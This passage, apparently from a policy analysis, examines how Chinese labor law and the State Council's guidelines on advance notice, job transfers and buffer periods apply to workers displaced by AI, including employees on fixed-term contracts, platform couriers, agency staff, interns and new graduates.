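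The Next Web reports that companies are already making small cuts to avoid scrutiny. This makes sense under Article 41, which requires employers to report larger cuts to the authorities and hold a consultation. However, The Next Web wrongly says that cuts of more than 10 percent of the workforce need government approval.

Informal pressure probably works best on companies that need something from the state, such as a license, a subsidy or a government contract. A large internet platform answers to many regulators, while a translation agency with eight employees may never hear from any of them. State-owned companies are the easiest to influence and may find it hard to refuse an "encouragement" from the General Office, because the state, as their owner, can instruct their managers and consider job losses when it reviews their performance.

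### Courts and company records

A court cannot rule against an employer for breaching task 6, but it may mention the guidelines when it explains a decision. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2009 rules on citation, judges in civil cases, which include labor disputes, base their rulings on laws, judicial interpretations and certain regulations. Article 6 of the rules allows them to use other normative documents in their reasoning if the case calls for it and they have found the document lawful and valid.

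Suppose the translator's company offered her one unsuitable post, gave her a day to decide and then dismissed her under Article 40(3). The court would have to decide whether the company genuinely negotiated over changing her contract. It could note that the State Council's General Office encourages early notice and help with moving to other work, and that the company provided neither, but it would still have to base its ruling on Article 40(3).

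Zhang Ying reasonably describes the guidelines as a "value reference" (价值参照) for courts. Their effect is modest, since judges in Guangzhou and Hangzhou were already examining training and transfer offers before October and now have an official text to cite when they do. The guidelines may make more difference to early notice, which had played no part in the courts' published reasoning.

A company's own records are likely to matter more. Zhang advises companies to attach a statement of the effect on jobs to each AI project when they approve it, to be able to explain the algorithms they use to manage staff, and to keep proof that training and transfers took place. She expects regulators and courts to treat such records as key evidence.

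The rules of evidence support her advice. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation, an employer that dismisses someone has to prove the facts behind the decision. If it holds a relevant document and refuses to produce it, arbitrators can draw conclusions against it. The same records can therefore help either side:

| Record | How it could help the employer | How it could help the worker |
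|---|---|---|
| Job impact statement from before the rollout | Management looked for ways to avoid dismissals | The company planned the change and could have foreseen its effects |
| Dated notice to staff | Talks began early, while there was still time to find another post | The notice promised support that never came |
| Written job offers with pay and duties | The company proposed real changes to the contract | The pay was far too low, or a better post was vacant |
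| Training records and test results | The worker had a fair chance and still could not do the new work | The worker passed, so the contract could have continued |

Avoiding written records is a mistake for an employer relying on Article 40(3), because without them it usually cannot prove that it negotiated, as the Guangzhou designer's employer found out. It might be a sound tactic for an employer that plans to settle with everyone and never expects to go to court. The courts therefore put real pressure on companies that dismiss people unilaterally and very little on those that pay them to leave.

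### Whether the duties should become binding

Zhang Ying thinks parts of the guidelines will become compulsory. She gives a timetable of one to two years for employment impact assessments, but does not predict when, or whether, companies will have to warn workers or give them a buffer period.

The treatment of platform workers supports her view that non-binding policy can become binding. The Next Web reports that China recently introduced rules on transparent algorithms, minimum pay and maximum hours for more than 200 million gig workers, with compliance due by 2027. The layoff rules are a less encouraging example, because the ministry published its draft in 2014 and Article 41 still lacks the detail on notice that the draft would have added.

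The union newspaper Workers' Daily argued for firmer intervention in a June editorial, four months before the guidelines. It said that society as a whole should share the gains from technology, and that AI adopted only to reduce the number of workers calls for caution. Such decisions, it wrote, "should not be left entirely to market forces" (Bloomberg News's translation). It also objected to companies "distilling" office workers' skills, which The Next Web explains as using employees' expertise to train the AI that then replaces them.

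Distilling somewhat strengthens the argument for a duty. An agent who spends six months correcting a chatbot's answers has helped build the system that takes her job, and her ordinary wage did not pay for that. Advance notice would at least let her know what she was working on and negotiate accordingly. However, Bloomberg's account of the editorial mentions no proposal for a fixed notice period or a minimum level of support.

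Wei Qijia, a researcher at a center under the state planning commission, would regulate fewer cases. Yicai Global reports that he wants rules against unnecessary displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. Such rules would not cover a hospital system that reads scans more accurately than people do. Ordinary cases like the retailer's are harder, because customers may get faster answers and slightly lower prices while 200 people lose their jobs. Yicai's report does not specify who would have to weigh those benefits against the job losses.

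One argument for giving companies leeway is that the government itself wants AI in most of the economy by 2030. 张均斌 (2026) writes in China Youth Daily (*“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期*) that the guidelines are meant to let workers respond sooner, not to slow technology down. The article cites an OECD survey of 8,000 companies in 14 countries, which found that only about 1 to 2 percent of those using AI had cut jobs because of it. On those figures, a general duty would impose paperwork on many employers to reach the few that cut jobs. A duty that applied only when a company planned to eliminate posts would avoid most of that paperwork.

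A better argument against a compulsory buffer period is that it would add to a company's costs in the early years of adopting AI, when the savings the company is supposed to share may not exist yet. Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford have described a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology at first brings more costs than gains. Companies have to reorganize their work and retrain people, and productivity may stagnate or fall for some time before it rises.

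The labor economist Cai Fang draws the opposite conclusion from the same curve. A company can save money by cutting staff at one stage of its work long before its overall productivity improves. Workers then lose their income while the economy gains nothing, and weaker spending may hold back the later recovery. Cai thinks the labor market would take too long to adjust by itself, and people would be hurt in the meantime. He wants the state to guide, reward and regulate how companies apply AI.

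Both arguments can be right, since they concern different people. The J-curve suggests that some companies adopting AI may not be able to afford to support their displaced staff, and that those workers will probably need support before the gains arrive. That is a reason to use public money for income during the transition, which Cai also supports. He wants broader social protection, partly because it is becoming harder to tell whether a person lost work through individual misfortune or a wider shock.

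Stricter duties could also discourage hiring. Cai already sees some employers neither dismissing nor hiring anyone because they are waiting to see what AI will do. If each new employee came with a compulsory buffer period, they might wait longer, or use agency workers and short contracts instead. Protecting people who already have jobs would then make it harder for young people to find their first.

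Some companies may benefit from complying voluntarily. Mark Pearson, an OECD official, told a forum in Shanghai that AI works much better where employers consult and train their staff as they introduce it. In an OECD survey, 89 percent of employees at companies that provided training thought AI had raised productivity, compared with 69 percent at companies that did not. The survey measured employees' opinions, though, and companies that train people may be better run in other ways. Employers also gain much less from preparing workers for jobs elsewhere than from training those who stay, so a purely voluntary request is weakest for workers who are leaving.

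Of the three measures in task 6, written notice would be the easiest to make compulsory. It costs the retailer almost nothing and is easy to check, and legislators could borrow the threshold of 20 people or a tenth of the staff from Article 41. To require employers to help people find other work, legislators would have to define what counts as help. For a paid buffer period, they would have to set a length and a wage level, and probably exempt or subsidize small firms. A six-month buffer would cost the retailer 9.6 million yuan.

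## Job losses and workers the protections miss

The dismissal rules and the request in task 6 are written for cases where a company ends an employee's job. A company that needs fewer people because of AI may be able to avoid dismissals by leaving posts empty, letting contracts run out or paying people to leave, and it need not mention AI. Many couriers, drivers and freelance translators have no employment contract to end.

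### Posts that nobody fills

A hiring freeze would let the online retailer shrink its team of 200 customer service agents without paying severance. If a fifth of them leave each year, about 100 remain after three years. The applicants the retailer would otherwise have hired lose out, probably without ever knowing it. AI's effects on employment, according to 新京报, include fewer openings for newcomers and new skill requirements in the remaining jobs.

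Advance notice and buffer periods cannot close this gap, because the company has nobody to notify and no contract to extend. Companies could publish their hiring plans to help students choose a field, but task 6 does not include this.

Researchers do not yet know how large the effect is in China. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a review from Peking University, summarizes a study by Hu Lianyi and colleagues that attributes a net gain of about 1.14 million posts between 2016 and 2021 to AI. This was 2.6 percent of the new posts on the recruitment platform studied. The study period ended before ChatGPT appeared, and studies abroad have since found that companies hire fewer beginners as they adopt generative AI. Li and Wang list whether this is also happening in China, including to interns and new graduates, as a question for future research.

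### Contracts that run out

A fixed-term contract ends on its last day, and national law does not require the employer to give a reason, 30 days' notice or an explanation to the union. Suppose an agent earns 8,000 yuan a month and her first two-year contract expires just after the AI system goes live. The retailer can decline to renew it and pay her 16,000 yuan, which is two months' wages.

The employer may have less choice after two consecutive fixed terms. Under Article 14 of the Labor Contract Law, a worker who proposes or accepts renewal at that point gets an open-ended contract unless she asks for another fixed term. The rule excludes workers guilty of serious misconduct and those the employer could dismiss for incompetence or after long illness. Article 14 is unclear on whether the employer must agree to renew at all.

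Guantao found that Shanghai courts generally let the employer decline to renew and pay ordinary severance, while courts elsewhere tended to let the worker decide whether to stay. Exceptions include a 2015 appeal in Dalian, described in Guantao's *申达劳动49*, in which the court took Shanghai's view. An agent who has completed two two-year contracts would receive 32,000 yuan in severance under the Shanghai approach. Under the other approach, she could keep her job or claim 64,000 yuan for unlawful termination.

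Those Shanghai rulings date from 2020 or earlier and may no longer be reliable, because the Supreme People's Court has since acted against some ways of avoiding the rule. Under its 2025 interpretation, agreed extensions that add up to a year or more count as another fixed-term contract.

Early notice would let the agent start looking for work months before her contract ends. A buffer period could be a short extension, but the retailer would have to keep it under a year to avoid creating another contract. Neither measure would give her a right to renewal.

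### Ten people's work done by three

In Zhang Ying's example, three people using AI do the work of ten, and seven have to go although the post survives. Suppose the ten are designers at a company with 500 employees, and the team shrinks over a year as follows:

| People | How they leave | What the employer must justify | Would notice or a buffer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | They resign for other jobs, and nobody replaces them | Nothing | No, they already have work |
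| 2 | Their first fixed-term contracts run out | Nothing beyond the expiry date | Yes, with more time to find work |
| 2 | They sign settlements | Nothing, unless they contest the agreement | Yes, if they learn why the company wants them to leave |
| 1 | The company dismisses her for incompetence | Two failures, with training or a transfer in between | Partly, if she gets real training |

Only one of the seven departures requires a statutory ground for dismissal, and the company is far below the threshold for an economic layoff. A court hearing the dismissed designer's case would examine her performance but not why the team shrank from ten people to three.

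The designers who settle without knowing why they lost their jobs may lose money. For a designer who earned 8,000 yuan a month for five years, an offer of severance plus one month's wage comes to 48,000 yuan. If she knew that AI had taken over her work, she might also know that employers had lost the publicized cases, and hold out for something closer to the 80,000 yuan due for unlawful termination. Task 6 would help her only if the company named AI as the cause in its notice, and the company has a financial reason not to.

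Some people leave before the company makes an offer. Wang Zhicheng, 32, wrote scripts for children's educational videos and often used AI in his work. He resigned to work independently after the parent company laid off roughly half of its 13 scriptwriters, according to Chan and Fu's Associated Press report, *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* (2026). Chan and Fu do not say whether AI caused those layoffs. Layoff counts do not include people who resign in such circumstances.

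### Whether honesty costs the employer

Zhang Ying thinks companies that admit to replacing people with AI do worst in court, because judges test the reason an employer gives rather than whether AI actually replaced the worker. She also doubts that employment risk assessments will catch hidden job cuts if the assessments depend on what companies choose to declare.

Her argument is strongest for settlements and expired contracts, where the employer needs no reason. It is weaker for dismissals, because the other grounds have conditions too and the employer must prove that it met them. If the company claims a designer was incompetent, for example, good reviews up to the month it introduced the AI would make that hard to prove.

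"Reorganization" is not a separate ground for dismissing an individual worker. The employer usually has to argue that the reorganization was a material change in objective circumstances, and then meet the same conditions as an employer that cites AI. Zhou's employer in Hangzhou at first cited restructuring rather than AI, and still lost.

Employers can still benefit from calling an AI-related dismissal a reorganization where courts accept a reorganization as a material change, as a Shanghai appeal court did in 2015. Nobody knows how often this works, because if AI never comes up in a dispute, the ruling won't appear in any collection of AI cases.

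A worker who suspects she lost her job to AI can look for evidence in the timing and in documents such as the announcement of the new system, requests to correct its output, a record of her shrinking workload and job ads for people to run it. She can also ask the arbitrators to make the company produce records that only it holds, such as the internal approval for the AI project.

A worker cannot win the case just by proving that AI caused the job loss, because no law forbids replacing people with AI. But the evidence can disprove the employer's stated reason. If records show that an AI system took over a designer's tasks in March, the employer's claim in May that she could no longer do her job looks invented.

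Chan and Fu report that Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, was laid off along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace humans in coding jobs. Fei had doubted that AI could do the work perfectly, but his bosses thought it was close enough. That conversation was his only evidence that AI was the reason for his layoff. Chan and Fu give no legal ground for the layoffs and mention no lawsuit.

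The boss's question suggests a motive but doesn't prove one, and a cut that large may have had several causes. The company had to follow the layoff procedure in Article 41 if it dismissed everyone unilaterally, whatever reason it gave, but not if the programmers signed agreements. A notice of the kind encouraged under task 6 would have given Fei more time and a dated document, rather than only a memory of the boss's question.

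Workers with good evidence also need someone who will act on it. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told NPR that Chinese law protects employees even better than German law in some respects. But Eli Friedman, who studies labor at Cornell University, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its laws rigorously.

### Platform workers and freelancers

The Labor Contract Law covers only people in a labor relationship with an employer, according to a guide from Fujian Province's labor department (福建省人力资源和社会保障厅). Many of the roughly 84 million people in "new forms of employment", such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, have no such relationship. *为灵活就业者消除后顾之忧* (经济日报, 2026) cites the national union federation for that figure and puts the wider group of flexible workers at more than 200 million.

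Some of these workers do have an employer in practice, though not on paper. 经济日报 warns platforms not to avoid a labor relationship by adding layers of franchisees and contractors or having workers register as sole traders. A court can disregard such arrangements, but the worker has to bring a case first. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants clearer tests for when a labor relationship exists, according to Xinhua's *给外卖骑手交社保，进展如何* (2026).

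A platform that starts using delivery robots can send its couriers fewer orders without dismissing them. Freelancers may keep their clients but earn less from them. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in his industry was less than half what it had been years earlier. For now, he gets extra work helping to train an AI model to translate.

Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan measured a similar fall in a 2026 study, summarized by Li and Wang, of more than 5 million online ads for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. ChatGPT lowered daily pay by about 19.9 percent on average in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, including translation, writing, design and programming. Pay fell because of lower demand from companies, not a rush of new freelancers. The data end in mid-2023, so they don't cover the effects of the much stronger systems that followed.

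AI may also shift more work to these less protected workers. Li and Wang cite a 2025 study by 刘行 and colleagues in which a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to AI increased the share of flexible workers in companies' demand for labor by 1.13 percentage points. Companies could pair cheaper flexible workers with AI and employ fewer low-paid full-time staff with little experience. They would then have fewer employees to compensate the next time they automate.

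Under task 14, officials are to encourage flexible and platform workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees. Few platform workers have joined. Tang Hongmiao (2026), writing in Workers' Daily, gives three reasons: the law ties the scheme to a standard labor relationship, local administration works poorly for people who move around, and workers who join alone pay the whole contribution themselves.

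Task 14 also calls for larger injury insurance pilots, which have grown quickly. They work much like ordinary work injury insurance, except that platforms pay per order. A 2025 notice from Chongqing's human resources bureau sets the basic rate at 0.01 yuan for a ride, 0.07 for a delivery by a newly included platform and 0.18 for a local freight trip. By the end of March 2026, the pilots had covered more than 27 million people in 17 provinces. The ministry then announced that it would extend them to 31 provincial-level regions, according to People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Expand Injury Insurance Program for New-occupation Workers* (2026). Huang reports that Jiangsu had insured 4.92 million people by the end of October.

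The insurance pays a courier who breaks a leg at work, but not one who loses half of his orders to robots. That loss also halves the contributions for his deliveries.

Task 13 calls for better consultation on workers' rights, which could give platform workers some influence over automation. An example is the October 2026 collective contract on algorithms at Zhongchu Zhiyun, a freight platform in Jiangsu. The contract covers how the platform assigns orders, though Huang does not list driverless trucks among its subjects. If the platform began giving the best routes to driverless trucks, it would be changing how it assigns orders, and drivers could argue that the contract entitles them to a say.

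A platform could easily give drivers advance notice of which routes it plans to automate and when. This would give them time to train or switch platforms, but it would not replace their income. A buffer period is harder to arrange because drivers have no fixed wage for the platform to keep paying. The nearest equivalent would be a guaranteed minimum number of orders for several months, which neither task 13 nor task 14 mentions.

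### Agency workers, interns and new graduates

Agency workers have employment contracts with the agency, not the host company. The 2012 amendments to the Labor Contract Law limit them to temporary, auxiliary or substitute posts and entitle them to the same pay as the host company's own staff in similar jobs, according to 天津职业大学's *2013 最新劳动合同法全文（修正案）*. When AI takes over their work, the host company will usually try to send them back to the agency. Under Article 58 of the law, the agency must give them contracts of at least two years and pay them at least the local minimum wage while it has no work for them.

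That is the closest thing in Chinese law to a compulsory buffer period, although the pay is low and comes from the agency rather than the company that automated. Advance notice from that company would give the agency time to look for another placement before the work ran out.

Employees of an outsourced call center may be worse off. If the retailer cancels the call center's contract because an AI system now answers its customers, the call center could argue in court that the change came from outside, since it did not choose the AI. Employers that automate by choice cannot make that argument. The call center would still have to meet the other conditions for a material change. Notice and a buffer for these workers would have to begin with the retailer, which is not their employer.

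Student interns normally have no labor relationship with the company, so the company can end an internship without paying severance. A few weeks' notice would do little for someone on a three-month placement, whose main loss may be the permanent job that such placements used to lead to.

New graduates have no employer. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026, NPR reports, though that figure does not show how much AI contributed. Li and Wang describe a study of about 1.62 million matches between applicants and jobs from 2021 to mid-2025. After ChatGPT and similar systems appeared, applicants' education became a better fit for the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs, but employers also asked for more skills and higher degrees. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表*, which draws on job ads worldwide, similarly finds that the entry-level posts most exposed to AI increasingly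 call for leadership and strategic thinking, skills employers once expected mainly of senior staff.

Task 13's measures against the misuse of algorithms could help job applicants, since the official text mentions fake job ads as well as discrimination. These measures could make competition for jobs fairer, but they would not create jobs. Graduates whom no company has hired cannot benefit from advance notice or from a buffer period that prolongs an existing job.
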